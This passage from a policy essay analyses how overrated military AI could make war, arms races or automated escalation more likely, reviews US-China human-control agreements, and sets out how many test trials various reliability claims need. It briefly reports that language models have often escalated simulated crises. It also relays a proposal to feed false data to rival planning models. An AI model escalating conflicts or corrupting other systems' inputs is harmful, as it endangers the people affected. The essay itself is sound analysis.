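p_A + p_B ≤ 1 + c_A + c_B

If each side has an even chance of winning a war and would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the territory by fighting, each will accept a share of 0.4 or more. That leaves 0.2 to bargain over, so peace is possible. But if planning software leads each side to overestimate its chance of winning by 0.15, each will demand at least 0.55. Those demands add up to 1.1, so no division of the territory can satisfy both sides.

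Modest overconfidence can prevent a settlement. With even odds, no settlement is possible if the two sides' combined overestimate of their chances of winning exceeds the combined cost of war, which is 0.2 in this example. Believers in military AI often expect it to make victory less costly as well as more likely, which would narrow the margin for error. If leaders thought drones had cut the cost of war to 0.05 for each side, no settlement would be possible once each side overestimated its chance of winning by slightly more than 0.05.

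Fearon did not think that disagreement about relative strength was enough to explain war, because rational leaders who disagree could compare their evidence and settle. He argued that they fail to do so because each side has private information about its strength and an incentive to misrepresent it to get a better deal. This description fits military AI well, since a force has reason to keep the details of good software secret and to boast about poor software. Each side will therefore doubt what the other says, and the disagreement can last.

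Some game theorists further object that A should become less confident when it sees that B is also willing to fight, because B may know something A doesn't. But if A's leaders assume that B's confidence comes from bad software or flattering subordinates, they have no reason to revise their own estimate. Fearon also deliberately left out leaders who reason badly, and automation bias could make leaders reason badly about a machine's forecast.

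The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* applies a similar argument to Taiwan. The PLA uses simulations and predictive software partly as a substitute for combat experience. Officers who fear contradicting Xi Jinping may filter the reports that reach him, and planning tools trained on those overly optimistic reports would produce overly optimistic assessments. Xi could then get the same mistaken assessment from his staff and from software that appears to be independent of them. The commentary compares this danger with Russia's misjudgement before its 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

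This mechanism is plausible, but the commentary does not measure how optimistic Chinese planning tools are. Russia's misjudgement also shows that leaders can make the mistake without AI. The commentary suggests that the United States and its allies feed false indicators to Chinese models to spoil their predictions. If the false data made Taiwan look easier to conquer, the deception could encourage the war it was meant to help prevent.

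Nuclear weapons make this kind of war much less likely because each side would lose more by fighting. In the model, if each side expects to lose at least half the value of the stake, the right-hand side of the condition is at least 2, so the condition always holds because neither side can put its own chance of winning above 1. Overrated AI would be dangerous mainly if leaders also believed they could keep the war limited. Some officials are planning for that possibility. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, as favouring limited options that "stand the chance of favorably managing escalation". The remark does not mention AI, but software that was supposed to predict an enemy's reactions could make such options look safer than they are.

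### A state that overrates its rival

A state can also overestimate its rival's AI. CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020) examined 58 journal articles that PLA officers, defence engineers and academics wrote between 2016 and 2020. These experts tended to credit the United States with more military AI than open sources supported, and sometimes relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American spending and forces.

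CSET compares their worries to the "missile gap" of the Cold War. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961, satellite pictures had helped show that the United States was ahead. The false belief had helped justify a large American build-up, but it did not lead to an attack. This is only one case, but it suggests that overrating a rival is more likely to cause an arms race than a first strike.

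The Chinese articles fit the same pattern, often citing the gap with the United States as a reason to speed up China's own work on AI and intelligent weapons. American officials make a similar case for speed. CSET disputed the idea that the American military was behind the PLA in adopting AI, which suggests that some Americans overestimated the PLA too. However, its study measured only the Chinese side, so the evidence that each country overrates the other is incomplete.

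Correcting such a mistake would be harder today, because satellite images can show how many missiles a country has but not how accurate its target recognisers are. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a 1987 treaty used a neutron detector to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They say that no comparable method exists for verifying what an AI system will do.

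Overestimation could lead to a first strike if it made a state fear for its nuclear weapons. Suppose China had 100 mobile launchers, and an American detector would find 60 of them in a war. If American missiles destroyed all 60, the other 40 would survive to retaliate. But if Chinese planners believed the detector would find 98, they would expect only two to survive. They would then have a reason to disperse the launchers early in a crisis, to fire on warning of an attack or, in the extreme, to fire first. Firing on warning would also make a false alarm far more dangerous. CSET singles out software that autonomously tracks Chinese road-mobile launchers as a system whose drawbacks American leaders should weigh carefully before building it.

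Chinese experts express this fear themselves. In the 58 articles, they most often argued that AI could increase the risk of miscalculation or escalation and weaken a country's ability to retaliate. They were particularly concerned that American AI could overwhelm Chinese air defences, expose command systems to attack or leave China less time to respond. The weapons that worried them included the AGM-158C, an American long-range anti-ship missile with some AI functions.

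Fearon's work suggests another reason to strike early. A state may expect its rival to become stronger and may not trust it to keep its promises after that. Suppose B thinks the odds are even today, but expects A's AI to raise A's chance of winning to 0.8 within a few years. If the stakes are worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, war now is worth 0.4 to B. Later, A would demand at least 0.7, leaving B with no more than 0.3. A could promise today to leave B with 0.45, but nobody could force A to keep that promise. Leaving aside what B would gain from peace in the meantime, B does better by fighting now. If A's AI would in fact have added nothing, B would have fought because of a wrong forecast, when it could have waited and still got at least 0.4.

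The CSET study is about six years old, and American military AI has improved a lot since then, so what was an overestimate in 2020 could be accurate today. CSET also compared the articles with public information, which may have understated secret American programmes. Engineers who want funding have a reason to exaggerate what a rival can do, and Chinese planners may know this and discount their claims.

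### Systems that react to each other

Suppose two rival navies have armed drones patrolling the same strait, and one drone fires after a false detection. Each side's software then responds to the other's attacks with stronger ones. If each response is 20 per cent stronger than the last and comes ten seconds later, the thirtieth comes five minutes after the first shot and is about 237 times as strong (1.2³⁰). If officers took an hour over each response, the same 30 rounds would last more than a day, which would give them time to investigate the first shot.

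The rule for responding matters as much as the speed. If each response were 20 per cent weaker than the last, the thirtieth would be about a thousandth as strong as the first shot. Real drones would also run out of ammunition long before the fighting grew 237-fold. Cyber weapons have no such limit, so an exchange between automated cyber systems might spread further.

Neither navy could test for this properly, because neither has the other's software. Testers can play an adapting enemy, but they have to guess what rules a foreign system follows, so two systems could each pass every test and still behave badly when they meet.

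The clearest real example is the crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to drive American share prices down by several per cent within minutes, although no trader had planned it. An automatic five-second pause in trading of one futures contract helped to stop the fall, and prices soon recovered most of their losses. No authority can impose such a pause on two navies, as an exchange can on all its traders, so each navy would have to build pauses into its own systems and trust the other not to exploit them.

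There is no documented case of this kind of escalation in war yet. Both sides in Ukraine use large numbers of drones, but people still control most of them, and the two armies are already at war. The danger would be greatest where rivals patrol close together in peacetime with systems that can fire by themselves. Defences that shoot down only incoming missiles are less of a concern, because they destroy a weapon in flight without striking the territory of the state that fired it.

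### Reasons to expect less escalation

AI could prevent some misunderstandings that older systems would cause. Petrov had to wait for radar to confirm or contradict the satellites, whereas a modern system could combine data from several kinds of sensor within seconds. If better software cut the false-alarm rate in the earlier example from one in 10,000 to one in a million, the daily chance of a false alarm would fall from about 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Better information about troop movements could also make each side's estimate of its chances more accurate, which would help them reach a settlement.

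This argument is strong where better sensors have performed well in tests under unusual conditions. But sensors mostly show where weapons are, not what leaders intend to do with them. Software that helps a government check that no attack is coming could reassure it, but the same software may also help it find its rival's launchers, which could alarm the rival.

Bold claims about AI may also be less dangerous when a government makes them to deter its enemies and its own planners privately discount them, but they still carry risks. CSET acknowledges the related criticism that official Chinese statements may be "cheap talk", and partly for that reason it studied journal articles by people closer to the work. The claims will do little harm if planners on both sides discount them, but they can deter only a rival that believes them, and that rival may race to catch up. There is also a risk at home,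 since a president or party leader may hear the claims more often than the planners' doubts.

Leaders who know that AI is unreliable may be cautious with it, as in 1983, when Petrov's doubts about the new system helped him to dismiss its warning. But such doubts may fade if a system works well for years, and China and Russia are building AI into their weapons despite the doubts of their own specialists. A leader who distrusts the warning system may also put forces on higher alert for fear that it will miss a real attack.

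The evidence is strongest for arms racing, because Chinese experts have openly used the American lead to argue for faster work. The 1983 alarm shows that false warnings can reach the people responsible for nuclear forces, though a person stopped that one. There is much less direct evidence that a leader would start a war because they overrated AI, or that automated systems would draw two states into war. Language models have often escalated simulated crises, but nobody knows how well this predicts what governments would do.

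### Agreements on human control

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that China had never said this before. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan (2026), Biden's former national security adviser, calls it the two leaders' first substantive joint statement on the national-security risks of AI, though he concedes that it may sound easy to agree on.

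The statement rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but it does not cover the information a person uses to decide on a launch. If a leader ordered a launch because of a false alarm from AI software, a human would still have been in control throughout. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a broader commitment to keep humans involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out nuclear decisions. Russia does not appear to have joined either commitment.

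Donald Trump and Xi went further in September 2026, at least in setting up ways to talk. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), they agreed to hold an AI dialogue, with its next exchange in November, and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. Erica Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither the dialogue nor the incident channel has any means of enforcement or verification. Lonergan regards them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, rather than as arms control.

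The incident channel could help most with false alarms and cyber operations that nobody ordered, since one government could quickly tell the other that it had not attacked. But the other government would have to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A government that receives a message in time must also believe it, even though a real attacker would send the same reassurance.

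The latest understanding came from a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without involving a human. The broader version could forbid autonomous weapons that the American directive allows, while the narrower one would change almost nothing, because commanders already decide whether to launch major operations.

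The Chinese account is more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says the two sides will draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Xinhua's Russian-language report quotes Xi calling on both countries to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. By early December there appeared to be no public sign that the incident channel was operating or that the two armed forces had signed their memorandum. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

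None of these agreements deals with a leader who is too confident of winning. Talks could do more about states that overrate each other. Before an earlier summit in May, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) recommended that the two leaders tell each other what they fear about AI and nuclear escalation. This would take little effort and not require either side to reveal its software. But Fearon's point about incentives applies here too, since each government might exaggerate its fears to make the other hold back.

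Older nuclear agreements are weakening. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus. An American official said in April that Washington had sent Russia and China detailed proposals on transparency and risk reduction, but *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) reports that diplomats could not confirm to Arms Control Today that a written proposal had been delivered. Perry World House still thinks the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons may be a more promising subject for agreement than either AI or nuclear arms in general, partly because concern about AI has already produced modest progress outside formal treaties.

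## What test evidence could support which doctrinal claims

Leaders would be less likely to overrate their own or a rival's AI if armed forces claimed only what their testers had shown. Broader claims would require more testing.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose testers try the launcher detector n times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p, and the trials are independent and representative of real use, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the 95 per cent upper limit. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the number of trials required:

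n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Testers need 29 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 10 per cent, 299 to show that it is below 1 per cent, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1 per cent. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

A short winning streak proves little about reliability. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes a contest in which an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. Even if the five fights were independent, the result is consistent with a program that loses up to 45 per cent of the time. The contest also involved only one pilot.

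Good systems can easily fail a test that allows no mistakes. A detector with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted limit, would get through 299 trials without a failure only 22 per cent of the time. Testers can allow a few failures if they run more trials. One failure in 473 trials, or two in 628, also shows that the rate is below 1 per cent. The 628-trial test raises this detector's chance of passing to about 39 per cent. Testers have to choose the number of trials beforehand, because a team that can stop whenever the results look good will pass too many bad systems.

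### Related trials and an adapting enemy

Many trials are less independent than they look. Suppose the testers' 300 pictures come from ten flights of 30 pictures each. Pictures from one flight share weather and light, and often the same vehicles. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pictures per flight and ρ measures how alike the results within a flight are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 pictures count as about 19 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 per cent to about 14 per cent. Testers who have seen no failures cannot estimate ρ from their own results, so they have to take it from earlier trials or assume the worst case, ρ = 1.

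An adapting enemy causes a different problem because it can choose the conditions. Suppose testers spread 300 trials evenly over ten camouflage patterns and see no failures. The upper limit for the average failure rate is 1 per cent, but each pattern had only 30 trials, so the limit for any one pattern is about 9.5 per cent. An enemy can paint every launcher in the pattern that works best. To show a failure rate below 1 per cent for even the worst pattern, testers would need 299 clean trials of each, or 2,990 in total. The trials would not measure the failure rate for an eleventh pattern, so an honest claim has to list the patterns tested.

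### What carries over after a model update

A new version of the model has not itself been tested. Repeating 299 trials after each monthly update would take 3,588 trials a year, and supporting a claimed failure rate of 0.1 per cent would take 35,940. Repeated testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass. If developers submitted 12 versions in a year and each had a true failure rate of 1 per cent, there would be a 46 per cent chance that at least one completed 299 trials without a failure.

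Testers can save some of this work by comparing the old and new versions. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two disagree, so:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreement

Suppose earlier trials showed, with 95 per cent confidence, that the old version's failure rate was below 0.1 per cent. Testers then run both versions on 10,000 recent, independent pictures, and the two give the same answer every time. This shows, also with 95 per cent confidence, that the versions disagree on less than about 0.03 per cent of such pictures. Together, the two limits put the new version's failure rate below about 0.13 per cent, with at least 90 per cent confidence. Nobody has to label the 10,000 pictures. If the versions had disagreed on 50 of them, people would have needed to check only those 50.

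This shortcut works only in conditions like those in which testers measured the old version. It works best for small updates, but a force that adopts an entirely new commercial model should expect many disagreements.

Test results for cameras, data links and airframes can usually carry over to a new model if it does not change the demands on those components. Testers should rerun every test the earlier model failed and every attack that worked against it, and recheck the confidence scores. They may also need to repeat user trials if the new version changes what appears on the screen.

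The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing recommends keeping test data from a system's whole history, partly because they show how much past upgrades changed its behaviour. If five upgrades each changed it very little, testers have some reason to expect the same of the sixth. They have less reason if the developers have changed the model's design or its training data.

### What each kind of evidence can support

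A benchmark score supports a comparison between systems on one set of pictures. It can justify rejecting a poor detector, but not claiming that a detector will work in a new theatre. The score also depends on how closely the test pictures resemble the training pictures. A Department of Defense guidebook warns that if the two sets are too alike, testers learn little about how the model handles unfamiliar conditions, and if they are too different, the model may fail without testers learning much. The choice of score can also affect how a system is built. In one of the guidebook's examples, a contractor is rewarded for detecting chemical attacks, so its detector raises more and more false alarms until troops cannot use it.

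Tests across an operating envelope support claims about the conditions tested. Unlike most mechanical equipment, machine-learning systems can fail at scattered points in the middle of the envelope. The guidebook describes comprehensive testing as "no longer feasible" for many of them. Mathematical proof can cover some of the gaps, but only for small models. The tool Neurify has verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 artificial neurons, which is orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model.

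Attacks by an independent team are the best evidence about worst-case accuracy. The Pentagon's testers recommend measuring average and worst-case performance separately. They measure the average across a planned spread of conditions, and find the worst case by searching for failures, using each result to decide what to try next. One successful attack can disprove a claim that a system is secure. If every attack fails, the force can say only that this team, with this much time and access, found no weakness. It cannot apply the 3/n formula to the failed attacks, because the team did not choose them at random.

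Calibration records support claims about when an operator can rely on a system's confidence score. If 450 of 500 independent detections scored around 0.9 are right, the true accuracy at that score is probably within about three percentage points of 90 per cent. That would justify a rule for acting on such scores in the same conditions, but the force would have to check them again in a new theatre.

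Only trials of people and software together can support a claim that AI improves decisions. The Department of Defense wants these trials to use representative troops instead of engineers, contractors or "golden" crews, and to include unusually heavy workloads. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), a report by an international commission launched by the Dutch foreign ministry, warns that officers who repeatedly rely on AI may lose the ability to judge for themselves whether civilian harm would be proportionate. The trials also need to be repeated, because a trial in the first month of use would miss that effect.

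Monitoring a system in use supports claims about how it performs now. Suppose investigators check a random sample of 300 recommendations each month, and the force suspends the system if seven or more are wrong. If the true error rate stays at 1 per cent, chance alone will trigger a suspension in about 3 per cent of months. If the rate rises to 3 per cent, the check will catch it in the first month about 80 per cent of the time. A rise to 2 per cent would be much harder to detect. The check works only if investigators can find out what was at each location. It also cannot justify the initial decision to use the system.

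### How much testing the official guidance asks for

The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, concluded that how much testing the Air Force needs for an AI system depends on urgency, risk, what users need and how predictable the system must be. They did not propose a single standard. They also expect users to compare an AI system with what they had before it, which requires measuring that baseline first.

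The Defense Science Board is a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon. Its *Test and Evaluation* (2024) argues that testing tied to programme milestones will not keep up with AI, and recommends continuous testing and continuous assessment of what the enemy can do. By the time a programme reaches its operational test, the threat assessment behind its requirements may be years out of date.

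The board suggests matching the testing method to how quickly a system must be updated. Software that recognises major weapons, such as tanks, may need updating only rarely, so people can test each version by hand. Equipment that jams roadside bombs may need a new version within days or hours, which calls for automated tests followed by human review. Electronic warfare systems that adapt during a fight leave no time for human review, so the board proposes limiting the inputs they can accept and the actions they can take, and having testers check those limits before the systems are used. It also recommends that systems alert operators to data unlike anything in the systems' training.

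The board's view of target recognition now looks too optimistic, because it assumes that targets and sensors change slowly. In Ukraine, Maven's suppliers sometimes had to revise its algorithms overnight. Target recognition in a new theatre therefore belongs in the same category as roadside bombs, where conditions change quickly.

GC REAIM recommends that all governments adopt national policies "demonstrably grounded" in rigorous testing, from the first idea for a system until its retirement. "Demonstrably" implies that a force should be able to show its evidence to someone else. The commission's five core recommendations include no numerical thresholds, so a government could endorse them all and still test very little.

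The Pentagon's guidebook has the most practical detail. It recommends that testers join a project before it becomes a formal programme and that contracts give them access to training data. But it describes the testing of generative AI, which includes language models, as "still in its infancy". The guidance is therefore weakest for the agents that Hegseth wants to use in planning.

### An example: "faster and better targeting"

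A strategic claim such as "AI will give our commanders faster and better targeting" is too vague to test. "Faster" could refer to the software alone or to the whole process, including human review. "Better" could mean finding more targets or hitting fewer wrong ones. The Department of Defense warns against similar requirements, such as that a system "detects targets as well as humans", because they do not specify whether the standard is the best human or the average one, or whether the system must match people on average or at their best.

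The force could break the sentence into parts it can test. The thresholds in the table are illustrative. A real force would set its own before testing, with stricter thresholds for weapons than for software that only suggests where to look.

| Part of the promise | Test | Result that supports it | Result that narrows or defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 20 matched missions with and without the software, timed from first detection to final decision | Faster in at least 15 missions | Faster only for fixed targets (narrows); checking uses up the time saved (defeats) |
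| Fewer wrong targets | Ordinary staff use the software to review 628 independent target files, some with planted errors, at wartime pace | At most two wrong approvals, if the current rate is 2 per cent | Passes only at a slower pace (narrows); errors exceed the current rate (defeats) |
| No loss of real targets | Count valid targets missed or rejected in the same files | No more than staff miss now | More misses of one type (narrows); more misses overall (defeats) |
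| Works wherever the force fights | 299 independent trials each in desert, forest, snow and darkness | No failures in any of the four | Failures in snow only (narrows); failures in all four (defeats) |
| Works against an enemy | An independent team with a copy of the software tries nets, paint and decoys, with 29 independent trials of each | No trick succeeds in any trial | One trick works, but staff can spot it (narrows); a cheap net hides most launchers (defeats) |
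| Stays true | Comparison with the old version after each update, and monthly checks in use | Few disagreements and fewer than seven errors in 300 | One update fails and the force withdraws it (narrows); nobody can establish the true answers (defeats) |

If the software made no difference, 15 or more of the 20 missions would be faster only about 2 per cent of the time. The test for wrong targets needs only 628 files because it assumes the force already knows its current error rate. A force that doesn't know this rate would also have to test staff without the software, and would need several times as many files.

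If the system passed everything except the trials in snow and darkness, the force could write in its strategy, "In daylight over desert and forest, staff using this software decide on targets faster than before, with fewer than one wrong approval in 100." This claim is narrower than the original, but a commander could plan with it. If the system passed only the timing test, the force should remove the word "better" from the original claim.

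Any force that uses "better" to mean "safer for civilians" is currently claiming more than the evidence supports. GC REAIM found little empirical evidence that using AI to identify targets in armed conflict reduces civilian harm.

### Testing in wartime

An army under attack may have little time for testing, but testers can run trials without live strikes by flying a drone over their own vehicles or replaying recorded video. At 100 independent trials a day, they could finish 299 in three days and 2,995 in a month. Simulation can add cases that are too rare or dangerous to stage, if testers check it against live results.

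A force in a hurry can also make a weaker claim. Twenty-nine clean trials are enough to support a failure rate below 10 per cent, which might be acceptable for software that tells a drone pilot where to look next but would not be for a weapon that fires by itself. Urgency can justify taking a larger risk, but a commander who takes it should know that the tests support only a limit of 10 per cent, not 1 per cent.

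A force can gather evidence while it fights by fielding software in stages. The Department of Defense recommends a limited release or trials with selected users, followed by monitoring with thresholds that trigger intervention. In the first stage, the software could run alongside a headquarters without showing its results to the staff, while testers compare its answers with what investigators later find. One unit could then use it as a second opinion. The force would let the software propose targets more widely only after it met the threshold for that use, and would return it to the earlier stage if monitoring showed too many errors.

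This approach works much less well for rare events. Testers could run software that warns of a nuclear attack in the background for years and count its false alarms, but they would have no real attacks to measure how many it would miss.

### Secrecy, legislatures and allies

Publishing a system's limits can help an enemy hide from it. The Department of Defense sees the same danger in invitations to tender, which can reveal what American systems cannot yet do. It suggests publishing only general requirements and sharing more in closed meetings with registered companies and, where necessary, in classified documents.

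A force could treat test results the same way. It could publish the number of independent trials, who ran them, which version they tested and whether that version met a threshold set in advance. It could keep secret the conditions in which the system failed and the attacks that worked. Outsiders would know that someone had done the tests, and launcher crews would learn very little.

Legislators could receive a classified report of the full results, including the failures and any waivers. They would need security-cleared advisers who understand the statistics, and enough independence to refuse to fund a system that failed. This arrangement suits the United States and most NATO members better than China or Russia, whose legislatures do not independently check the armed forces.

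Allies could also share the testing. Norway could test a detector in snow and Spain could test it over dry ground, and every ally that bought the system could use both sets of results. If ten allies each ran 300 independent trials of the same version without a failure, the 3,000 trials together would support an average failure rate below 0.1 per cent across the ten sets of conditions, but each country's 300 would support only a rate below 1 per cent for its own conditions. The allies would have to agree on what counts as a failure, and a country that changed the software could no longer rely fully on the others' results. Sharing would also expose the system's weaknesses to more people, so the allies might exchange pass marks and trial numbers widely but restrict the details of successful attacks to the teams that have to fix the weaknesses.
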